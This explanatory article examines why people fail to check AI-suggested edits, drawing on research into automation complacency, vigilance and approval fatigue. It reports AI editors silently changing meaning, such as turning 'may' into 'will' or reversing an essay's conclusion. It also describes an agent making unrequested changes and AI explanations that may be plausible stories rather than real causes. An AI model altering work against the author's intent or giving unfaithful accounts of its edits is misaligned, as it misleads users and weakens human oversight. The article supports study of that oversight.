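# Human checking of AI-suggested edits: complacency, fatigue and missing reasons

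## What checking an AI-suggested edit involves

An AI-suggested edit is a change to a text, a program or a record that an AI system proposes or makes, subject to a person's approval. Grammar checkers, word processors and coding assistants produce many such edits, from single commas to thousands of lines of code. The reviewer, who is often also the author of the work, can accept, change or reject them. This review protects the work only if the reviewer examines the edits. Research on pilots and other operators found long ago that people watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while, and researchers are now studying how far this holds for edits made by writing and programming tools.

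An author might run a short report on a clinic's pilot scheme through an AI editor and get back 40 suggested edits. Thirty-nine are harmless changes that fix commas, remove a repeated word or split long sentences. The other changes "the new schedule may reduce waiting times" to "the new schedule will reduce waiting times". The author meant "may", because the pilot was small and its result could have been due to chance.

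That makes it a harmful edit, one that makes the work wrong or changes its meaning against the author's intent. It is also a silent error, because the new sentence is grammatical and nothing on the screen sets it apart from the other 39. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, explains that with a similar pair, a reader of "may persist" can still allow that the effect disappears, while a reader who accepts "will persist" has to set that possibility aside. The example is plausible, because most of the language models that Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* were more likely to raise the certainty of a text than to lower it when rewriting.

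### Five steps behind one click

To catch the bad edit, the author has to notice the change, compare the new wording with the old, work out why the editor made the change, test the new wording against the source or the intended meaning, and then decide whether to accept it. This takes about a second for a comma, but testing "will" requires going back to the pilot's numbers.

The closest observations of this kind of checking come from software, where developers routinely review each other's changes. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, observed ten developers at one company through 34 reviews and analysed the questions they asked. The developers began with the context of the change and the reason for it. They then cycled through understanding the code, assessing it and choosing what to do next, and rarely returned to the opening questions.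 Wurzel Gonçalves (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers do 25 reviews. These reviewers began in much the same way, then moved on to reading, testing and discussion.

The author with 40 edits works in the opposite order, seeing each change first and then having to guess its purpose. These developers also knew a researcher was watching, which may have made them more thorough than usual. The studies describe what people do when they check a suggestion, but they don't show how often people check.

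An author can skip any of these steps, and the final click will look the same. Authors skip noticing when they press a button that accepts a batch of edits together. Grammarly, which makes a widely used writing assistant, built such a button because paying users found it tedious to accept corrections one at a time. Authors skip comparing when they read only the new sentence, which reads well on its own. Programmers similarly check code without reading it in full. *Grounded Copilot*, a 2022 study of people using GitHub's code-suggesting assistant Copilot, found that they validated suggestions by "pattern matching", for instance by glancing at the control structures to see whether the code had the shape they expected, and that this let them reject unsuitable code quickly. Pattern matching would not catch a change from "may reduce" to "will reduce", because both phrases have the same shape.

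People tend to check suggestions less thoroughly before they stop checking altogether. A participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, said the suggestions they accepted "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". The clinic report's writer presumably hopes that the schedule works, so they would easily accept "will reduce" if they checked only whether it contradicted what they were going to say.

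With code, the weaker test is often to run it and see whether it crashes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code and found that 52.8% mentioned running it, 22.5% inspecting the output, 19.4% reading the code and 8.9% consulting documentation or another reference. Running the code catches many mistakes, but it can miss those that don't cause a crash, such as silently dropping a tenth of the patients from the data.

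### When the reason is out of reach

If the author knew that the editor had changed "may" to "will" to make the tone more assertive, they could tell that the edit had nothing to do with the evidence. Reviewers often cannot find out why an edit was made, and this can happen in four different ways.

Sometimes the tool offers no reason. QuillBot, another writing assistant, tells users that only specific types of grammar suggestion come with an icon for more information. For the rest, the reviewer sees only the correction and has to work out the reason for it. This is unhelpful, but it avoids the risk that the reviewer will mistake a poor explanation for a good reason.

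Some suggestions initially show only a label. Grammarly's *Our New Grouped Suggestions Help You Improve Your Writing Even Faster* (2020) describes suggestions sorted under headings such as "Rewrite for clarity" and "Reduce wordiness", with a full explanation one click away. These headings name the kind of improvement but not how the edit changes the claim. The tone group offers replacements for phrases that sound "unconfident". That could well include "may reduce", although in the clinic report this hedge gave information about the pilot. *AI Literacy*, a tip sheet from the Rhode Island School of Design, advises students to look through Grammarly's settings for things they may not want, such as sounding "more confident".

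A fluent explanation can be worse than a label, because it may have little to do with what produced the edit. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* suggests that reviewers ask Copilot Chat, an AI assistant, questions such as "Why were these changes needed?" The assistant bases its answer on the finished change, so it may give the real cause or only a plausible story about the code, and the reviewer cannot tell which from reading it. GitHub also points reviewers to linked issues and discussions, which are better evidence if people wrote them before the change was made.

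A checker can describe an edit accurately and still wrongly approve it. In Kaliutau's experiment, which used AI models as the checkers, one model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit. The model approved the same change inside a longer rewrite, mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its stated reason. A human reviewer who skimmed that reason would have seen the problem named and dismissed in the same sentence.

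In the remaining case, nothing is wrong with the reason, but the reviewer lacks the information to judge it. "Changed to 'will' because the follow-up data confirm the effect" would be a good reason if true, but a reviewer without the follow-up data cannot check it. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* includes a sample request for Copilot to update a table with numbers from an email. A co-author who never received the email can see the new numbers but cannot compare them with the source.

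Reviewers can also lack the skill to check an edit. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. The share was at most 12.9% in every experience band up to seven years, but 50.0% among those with 8 to 15 years. These are self-reports from little more than a hundred people, and experienced developers may read more because they are responsible for the result. Still, we would expect such a jump if reading code is worth the effort mainly for people who can tell by reading whether it is correct.

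### What each form of review shows

How much of this work the reviewer must do unaided depends on the form in which the edit arrives.

An inline suggestion appears at the cursor, usually in grey. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an editor in which pressing Tab accepts the grey text up to the next punctuation mark and turns it black, like the rest of the draft. Seeing the suggestion in its sentence helps the writer check it. But inline suggestions mostly add words, so the writer has no earlier version to compare them with, only an idea of what to say. Once the text is black, a later reader cannot tell which words came from the AI.

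Tracked changes suit the clinic report much better because they show "may" struck out with "will" beside it. Microsoft warns that Copilot makes direct changes to a Word document, and Word tracks them only if the Track Changes setting is on. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced tracking at the level of single words, which helps because a one-word change is hard to spot when a whole paragraph is struck out and replaced. Even so, a changed comma gets the same coloured mark as a change from "may" to "will". The same release lets users ask Copilot for a summary of all pending changes, but an author who reads only the summary is checking an AI's account of the edits rather than the edits themselves.

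According to Microsoft's help page, if Copilot edits a paragraph that has a comment attached, the comment may disappear. An edit could therefore remove both a hedge and the comment explaining it, such as "keep 'may', the result could be chance".

People value seeing what an edit changes. In the user study of *TreeWriter* (2026), an AI writing tool for long documents, one participant using a plainer editor asked, "Can I use an external diff tool?" (a diff shows the differences between two versions). Another said that TreeWriter's highlighted changes saved effort. Yet many participants also said that they often accepted suggestions without close inspection, despite a confirmation dialogue.

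When an AI rewrites a whole passage, the reviewer must first work out which old sentence each new one corresponds to, and comparison software helps little because nearly everything has changed. Kaliutau planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 passages, then had a model reword everything around the altered sentence. Outside that sentence, the median overlap in wording between the original and the rewrite was 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical. Four AI judges wrongly approved the same altered sentence more often inside the rewrite than alone, by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points depending on the judge. The figures do not transfer to human authors, because the judges were language models and a closer look at 24 of the rewrites found possible further shifts of meaning in 20. Human authors do, however, face the same problem of matching up two texts that share few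 words.

A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a reviewer examines before the project accepts them. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* describes the usual display, with added lines in green and removed lines in red. Reviewers may have to click again to see the surrounding code, and the reason for the change is often in another tool, a complaint that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues make about review software in general. GitHub lets reviewers mark each file as "Viewed", but they can do this without reading it. They can also hide whitespace changes, which reduces clutter but can conceal a meaningful change in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. Bitbucket, a rival service, shows at most 8,000 changed lines and 200 files in one diff, according to Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*, and an AI agent can produce more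 than that.

With a permission prompt, a person must approve an AI agent's action, such as running a command or modifying a file, before the agent carries it out. The person sees one step, often without the plan it belongs to and always without its result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as the default for the company's coding agent, and acknowledges that users click "approve" a lot and their attention fades. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans to an "auto mode" in which the agent works for longer without asking.

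### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

If the author accepts all 40 edits, several things could have gone wrong, including automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has worked well. An author who found the first 22 edits fine and stopped reading at the 23rd was complacent. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion over other available evidence, including one's own judgment. An author shows this bias if they read "will", remember that the pilot was inconclusive, and conclude that the software must be right. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observed that researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and they offered one model for both.

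Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, whatever the cause. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. Both imagined authors overrelied. An author who accepts 40 edits unread is complacent, but has not overrelied if all 40 are harmless.

The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting correct output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with lawyers' use of AI, therefore calls for measuring both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also requires measuring the two together. The second rate alone would not reveal underreliance, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

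The acceptance rate mixes these two rates with a third quantity, the share of edits that are harmful. Call that share *h*, the share of harmless edits accepted *a*, and the share of harmful edits caught *c*. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × (1 − *c*)

In the clinic report *h* is 1/40. If the author accepts every harmless edit, the acceptance rate is 97.5% with perfect checking and 100% with none. The entire distance between a flawless reviewer and an absent one is 2.5 points, and a little fussiness about commas swamps it:

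| Reviewer | Edits accepted | Harmless edits accepted | Caught "will"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, rejects only "will" | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 39 of 39 | Yes |
| Accepts everything unread | 40 of 40 (100%) | 39 of 39 | No |
| Dislikes one comma, accepts the rest | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 38 of 39 | No |
| Rejects five edits on taste, misses "will" | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 34 of 39 | No |

Judged by acceptance alone, the last of these looks the most careful.

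Real figures have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, which may well be right. It also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer of the 40 edits would have approved slightly more than 97%. Grammarly reported about 98% "accuracy" for its batch button, but it counted a suggestion as accurate if users accepted it and did not later undo it, so a "will" that the author never noticed would count as accurate.

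Acceptance also reveals little about what the person was thinking. Someone who would have made the same correction anyway has agreed with the AI without relying on it, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement alone does not show how the advice affected the decision. People may also check an edit after accepting it. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers used Copilot and then labelled recordings of their own sessions. Copilot's logs held only what the tool displayed and whether the programmer accepted, rejected or browsed suggestions. The recordings showed that people sometimes accepted code before verifying it, for example because they wanted to see a whole function before judging any of it. Someone has to examine the edits themselves and establish which were harmful to learn how many harmful ones get past reviewers.

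## How often AI edits change what a text says

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared AI revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. University students wrote the 86 essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student revised a first draft after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers then had three AI models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) revise the same first drafts. The students' revisions served as a baseline because any revision changes an essay somewhat.

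### Grammar edits that change an argument

The models worked under five instructions: to improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". After Claude's grammar edit, the conclusion was that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit swapped the two sides of the comparison, so a point in favour of the cars now appears as a reason to wait. It also removed "perhaps", which made the claim more certain, as the change from "may" to "will" did in the clinic report. The new version has no typos, so a student skimming for them could miss both changes.

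To measure such changes across all the essays, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They reduced each list to two numbers so that they could plot every draft as a point and every revision as an arrow. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed towards essays that supported self-driving cars.

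The models also replaced more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies and higher scores mean greater divergence, most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

The measurements support a weaker claim than the study's best-known finding, which is that models change the meaning even when the user asks only for grammar edits. The example above does fit that finding. But without the expert's feedback, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on the map. With the feedback, Gemini's edits moved them by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042, about three times as far. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models were asked to fix the grammar while also being given advice to change the argument.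 Much of the extra movement may come from following that advice.

The results for "minimal" edits need similar care, because the prompt told the models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which encourages changes to nearly every sentence. As measured with a second embedding model, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.240 under this prompt and by 0.051 under the grammar prompt, both without feedback. People who want only small corrections should probably avoid the word "rewrite" in their prompts.

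Distance on the map is also a poor measure of harm. Making chatty prose formal can move an essay a long way without altering any of its claims, while changing "may" to "will" would hardly move it. Writers might welcome some of the larger shifts, particularly those that an expert had recommended. Abdulhai and colleagues show that a grammar edit can reverse a conclusion and that models revise more heavily than students do, but they do not show what share of grammar edits are harmful.

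### Damage over a long series of edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures damage more directly. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Every editing task comes with its reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both tasks perfectly, the result matches the original ledger. Any difference in content counts as damage, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

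A program written for each kind of document compares the versions. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers tried embeddings as a substitute, but these tended to overrate damaged documents, as did AI judges. This is another reason not to read too much into distances on the essay map.

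Each of 19 models went through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, per set of documents. By the end the models had lost 50% of the score on average. The three strongest lost about 25%:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
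| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

Laban and colleagues describe this as corrupting 25% of document content. The figure is a 25-point drop in a weighted score, so it doesn't mean that one word in four was wrong.

Individual documents mostly declined in sudden drops, although the averages fell slowly. Many round trips were almost perfect, and then a single one would lower the score by 10 to 30 points or more. The researchers call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for over 80% of the damage done by each of the three strongest models. A critical failure can still be hard to notice, since one wrong quantity in a short recipe may lower the score by many points.

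Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and at some point in 38.1%. So in about five out of six of the runs with a critical failure, the first one came after the first round trip. A user who checked the first two edits carefully and then relaxed would have missed it. The other 62% of runs had no critical failure, which can make it seem reasonable to relax.

Weaker models mostly damaged the text by deleting content, while stronger models mostly kept the content but made it inaccurate.

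These figures come from a stress test, and ordinary editing should do less damage. Nobody reviewed the documents between edits, so errors could build on one another. Many tasks also involved reorganising a whole document, and the researchers found that GPT-5.2 was worse at splitting, merging and classifying than at local changes, which are most of what a grammar checker makes. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is plausible. When the researchers gave models tools, the results got worse, though the set-up was basic.

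Results also varied widely with the type and length of the document. Strong models lost less than 1% on Python code. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. A single figure such as "corrupts 25%" is therefore a poor guide to what a tool will do to a two-page report.

### Newer models and smaller edits

The models in the table are no longer the newest, and scores on this test have risen quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5. Laban told VentureBeat that if this progress continues, models will soon reach the top of the scale.

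In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested a newer system in September 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a model labelled gpt-6-sol, as well as two other products, WorkBuddy and Doubao. The 170 tasks were edits to spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents, and the researchers specified what had to change and what had to stay the same in each task. The scores are not comparable with those from DELEGATE-52, but the 50 easiest tasks, such as correcting a date or a value in one file, are much closer to routine editing.

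Codex made every requested change in those 50 tasks, but in eight of them, all spreadsheets, it also made a hidden worksheet visible without being asked. On the 70 medium tasks, 49 of its files contained every required change, but five of those still failed the test overall. All three products failed all 50 of the hardest tasks, which involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together. That result overstates how poor the edits were, because a single failed check fails a task and the checks can reject acceptable alternatives. The unhidden worksheets may not matter to users either.

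Some of the failures would matter, though. WorkBuddy correctly changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the condition that required a compliant invoice. In another file, according to the person running the test, it replaced a formula for an average with the current value, which would no longer update when the data changed. In both cases the requested change looked correct, so a reviewer who checked only that change would miss the error next to it.

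People also make errors when they edit documents. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave human annotators and AI agents the same detailed instructions for formatting Word documents. The people got every required attribute right in 50.0% of tasks, and the best agent did so in 62.9%. The study tested formatting rather than meaning, but it shows why an AI error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 has no human comparison.

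None of these studies supplies *h*, the share of harmful edits, for the editor used on the clinic report. The report's author would want a measure close to the "collateral damage rate" in *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of revisions to scientific manuscripts. This rate is the share of sentences that a revision damages among those unrelated to the requested change. An author could estimate something similar by comparing a sample of past edits with the originals, but the sample has to grow as the tool improves. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful edit, the author must check about 120 edits if one in 40 is harmful, and about 1,200 if one in 400 is.

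### Why fewer errors can be harder to find

The same arithmetic applies to a single report. Suppose the author has time to check only ten of the 40 edits, picks them at random and recognises any harmful edit on sight. If eight of the 40 are harmful, there is a 92% chance that the ten include at least one, which gives the author reason to check the rest. If only one is harmful, the chance is 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, the author sees ten good edits and reasonably concludes that the tool is working well.

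A reviewer may not recognise an error on sight, since "800 g of butter" reads as well as "200 g of butter". When errors are crude, such as a garbled word or a missing section, a reviewer can skim the text and compare only the passages that look wrong with the original. Fluent errors don't look wrong, so the reviewer has to compare the whole text. Skimming therefore catches less as models move from deleting content to distorting it.

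Edits are easier to check when errors cluster. A reviewer who knows that a tool mishandles tables can read the tables closely and the rest quickly. If errors are scattered through ordinary sentences, the reviewer has to read everything closely. In DELEGATE-52, a run of clean edits did not guarantee that the next would be clean.

A better tool usually leaves fewer errors in the finished work, even if its reviewer becomes less careful. If a tool makes 1,000 edits, 50 of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones, ten get through. Suppose an improved version makes only five harmful edits in 1,000. The reviewer now has to read 200 edits for each harmful one, up from 20, and may lose concentration and catch only 20% of them. Even then, only four harmful edits get through.

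The gain disappears if the improved tool also leads people to accept much more editing. At 5,000 edits, the same 0.5% makes 25 harmful ones, and a reviewer who catches 20% of them misses 20, twice as many as with the worse tool. These catch rates are invented. The audits tested only the edits and did not measure how much a reviewer's attention falls as errors become rarer, which varies by reviewer.

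## Theories of why people stop checking

Some theories hold that people stop checking because of the job itself, and others that the cause is competing work, tiredness or repetition. Economists add that skipping a check can be a sensible use of time. Anyone designing an editor needs to know which explanation is right, because a break would help a tired reviewer but not one who has decided that checking commas isn't worth the effort.

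### A job that people do badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including checking that the machine works. The irony is that a company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then relies on the operator to notice when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible, because even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop watching closely once the machine has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a reviewer can tick GitHub's "Viewed" box without noticing what is in the file.

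Operators often cannot follow how a computer reached a decision, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The clinic report's author is in this position when they see "will" without a reason. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

People also lose knowledge of a task when they stop doing it themselves. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who only supervises never develops. Similarly, an author who wrote "may" in a sentence probably remembers why, but a colleague reviewing an AI-written draft didn't choose the wording and so has no reasons to recall.

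If Bainbridge is right, reviewers should check less well as the tool becomes more reliable and as they do less of the writing, and telling them to concentrate should help little. The theory fits editing imperfectly, because an industrial plant keeps running while the operator thinks, whereas a reviewer can take their time over a suggested edit. The points about missing reasons and fading knowledge therefore apply to editing better than the point about speed.

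### Attention that goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on the person's other tasks. In the studies that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. People's attention shifts to the manual tasks because those visibly go wrong if nobody does them, while the automated task usually runs well without supervision. When nothing bad happens, people learn that neglecting the automated task was harmless and neglect it a little more, a pattern psychologists call "learned carelessness". Experts show it as well as beginners, and experience does not cure it.

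This account predicts that an author would check the same 40 edits better on a quiet morning than while answering messages, but Bainbridge's account predicts that the author would have trouble checking them even on the quiet morning.

Inattention also explains how someone can look at an edit and still miss the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias, like complacency, depends partly on attention. An author may read "will" in an edit and know that the pilot was inconclusive, but not connect the two.

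### Tiredness, boredom and repetition

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. This decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them is called the vigilance decrement.

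Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. According to depletion theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, so a more demanding task should speed up the decline. According to underload theories, watching is so dull that the mind wanders, so a more demanding task should slow the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments that support each, and one in which performance declined least at a moderate level of demand. According to other theories, the resource never runs out, but people either lose control over where it goes or unconsciously weigh up whether something else would now be more rewarding.

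These theories suggest different remedies. A reviewer who has run out of a mental resource needs rest, whereas a bored one might do better with a harder task, such as saying what each edit changes. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that people cannot sustain perfect attention even in theory, which is a good reason not to design a review process that depends on it.

It is unclear how much of this research applies to edits. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, while a medical scan stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An edit stays too, so an author whose mind wanders for ten seconds can go back to it. Authors also set their own pace, which tends to help, and they may care about the result. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people reading mammograms did not get worse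 at spotting signs of cancer over time. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that laboratories create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears in realistic driving and surveillance. We expect a small effect at most for 40 edits that take ten minutes. A decrement is more plausible for a developer who reviews an agent's code all afternoon.

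Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or warning that keeps recurring without consequence. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes a definition that excludes the effects of tired eyes or muscles, so a fully rested person can be habituated. Habituation depends on how many similar prompts the person has seen. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar weakening in the brain's response.

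Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a message they already know. It becomes dangerous when prompts look the same but their contents differ, as with permission prompts, where the command changes but the box around it doesn't. Habituation can even affect new warnings that resemble familiar notifications, according to *When information security depends on font size*.

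People who work with AI agents often use the term "approval fatigue" to mean that users pay less attention to approval requests as the number of requests grows. Although "fatigue" suggests a cause, the term only describes the pattern. The user may be tired, habituated or busy, or may have concluded that reading the prompts isn't worth it.

### When a check pays for itself

The last possibility needs some arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that an edit is harmful, *d* the chance that a check catches it if it is, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. A check pays when

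*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 1% of edits are harmful, a check catches 60% of those, and each one that gets through takes 30 minutes to fix. A check then saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 30 minutes, or 10.8 seconds, on average. A five-second look at the edit therefore saves more time than it takes, but a 60-second search for a missing reason doesn't. Even if the search caught every harmful edit, it would save only 18 seconds on average.

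Of 500 edits, about five would be harmful, and an author who checks every edit would catch three and miss two. At five seconds each, the checks take about 42 minutes and save 90. At 60 seconds each, they would take more than eight hours to save the same 90 minutes. Missing reasons can therefore make checking take more time than it saves.

But the 1% is an average, and a quick look can show that a particular edit is riskier. If one in five edits that change "may" to "will" is harmful, checking such an edit is worth 216 seconds, well over the 60 seconds the search takes. The sensible policy in this example is to glance at every edit, because the author needs that glance to find the few edits that touch a claim and need a proper search.

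An author who doesn't check edits can also reject them unread. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares trusting, ignoring and verifying an AI's output, and shows that verifying is never the best choice once it takes enough effort. In the example above, accepting an edit unread has an expected loss of 18 seconds. If a typical harmless edit is worth less than that to the author, as many comma changes must be, rejecting the whole batch is better than accepting it unread.

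*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code review. It argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is the rational response "even for someone who intends to be careful". *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose work waits in a queue. Each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays everything behind it, so when the team is busier, a draft must carry more risk to be worth checking, even if the check takes no longer. Errors that get through then create extra work, which lengthens the queue.

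Reviewers can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking a draft then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the tool's error rate is above that level, a reviewer who knows the rate checks just enough to reduce the share of drafts with errors to about 0.85%. A better tool therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the tool is good enough to leave unchecked. This result holds exactly only under particular assumptions about how searching finds errors, and Lijo reports that it weakens under others.

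Lijo also calculates how much time reviewers lose by trusting a tool too much. In one version of the same example, the tool makes errors in more than 8.5% of drafts, and the reviewer thinks it errs a tenth as often as it really does. The reviewer finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but the missed errors take up enough time later to produce a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimated the error rate tenfold would lose only about seven minutes. If the figures are roughly realistic, reviewers who are unsure about a tool should lean towards suspicion.

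All of this assumes that the person who saves time by skipping checks also loses the time to errors, but often someone else does. Suppose that of the 30 minutes lost to each harmful edit, the author loses five and the readers lose 25. A check now saves the author only 1.8 seconds on average, so the author will skip even the five-second look. Over 500 edits, the author correctly calculates that skipping the checks saves about 27 minutes overall, while the readers lose 75 minutes. In an economic model by Mackowiak, people with limited attention stay unprepared for improbable events, and under some conditions society would be better off if they thought about those events more carefully.

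### Rare errors and the threshold for objecting

Many edits look slightly odd, and the reviewer has to decide whether that is enough to object. Signal detection theory describes this decision and shows that a reviewer who reads everything can still miss most of the errors.

Imagine that each edit strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Harmful edits look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each group. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d'* ("d-prime") and says how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. It has nothing to do with the *d* in the cost-benefit rule. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out, one can calculate it from the share of harmful edits that the reviewer objects to, *H*, and the share of harmless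 ones, *F*:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations.

The reviewer objects to every edit above some threshold of suspicion. The best threshold depends on *p* and on how much worse it is to miss a harmful edit than to reject a harmless one. If a miss is *k* times as bad, the threshold should lie at

*d'*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/(*p* × *k*)]/*d'*

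standard deviations above the average harmless edit. With *d'* = 2, this gives:

| Share of edits that are harmful | How much worse a miss is | Harmful edits missed | Harmless edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equally bad | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | Equally bad | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 times | 16% | 16% |

The first two rows describe a reviewer who tries to minimize total mistakes, counting both harmful edits accepted and harmless edits rejected. This reviewer misses 16% of harmful edits when half of all edits are harmful, but 90% when only 1% are, with the same skill and effort. At the 1% rate, 1,000 edits include ten harmful ones, and the reviewer catches one. Keeping the threshold from the first case would have caught about eight, but would also have rejected 157 harmless edits. Minimizing total mistakes is therefore a poor goal when harmful edits are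 rare, because accepting everything unread produces nearly as few mistakes.

The stakes are represented by *k*. If missing a harmful edit is 100 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the reviewer should go back to missing 16% of the harmful edits, even though that means rejecting 16% of the harmless ones. That may be a good trade for a change to the main claim of a clinic report, but it would be absurd for commas. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore defines overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

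People seem to shift their thresholds for reporting a target when targets become rarer. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarer targets made people much more reluctant to report one, but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets. The shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards can shrink the effect, as the theory predicts.

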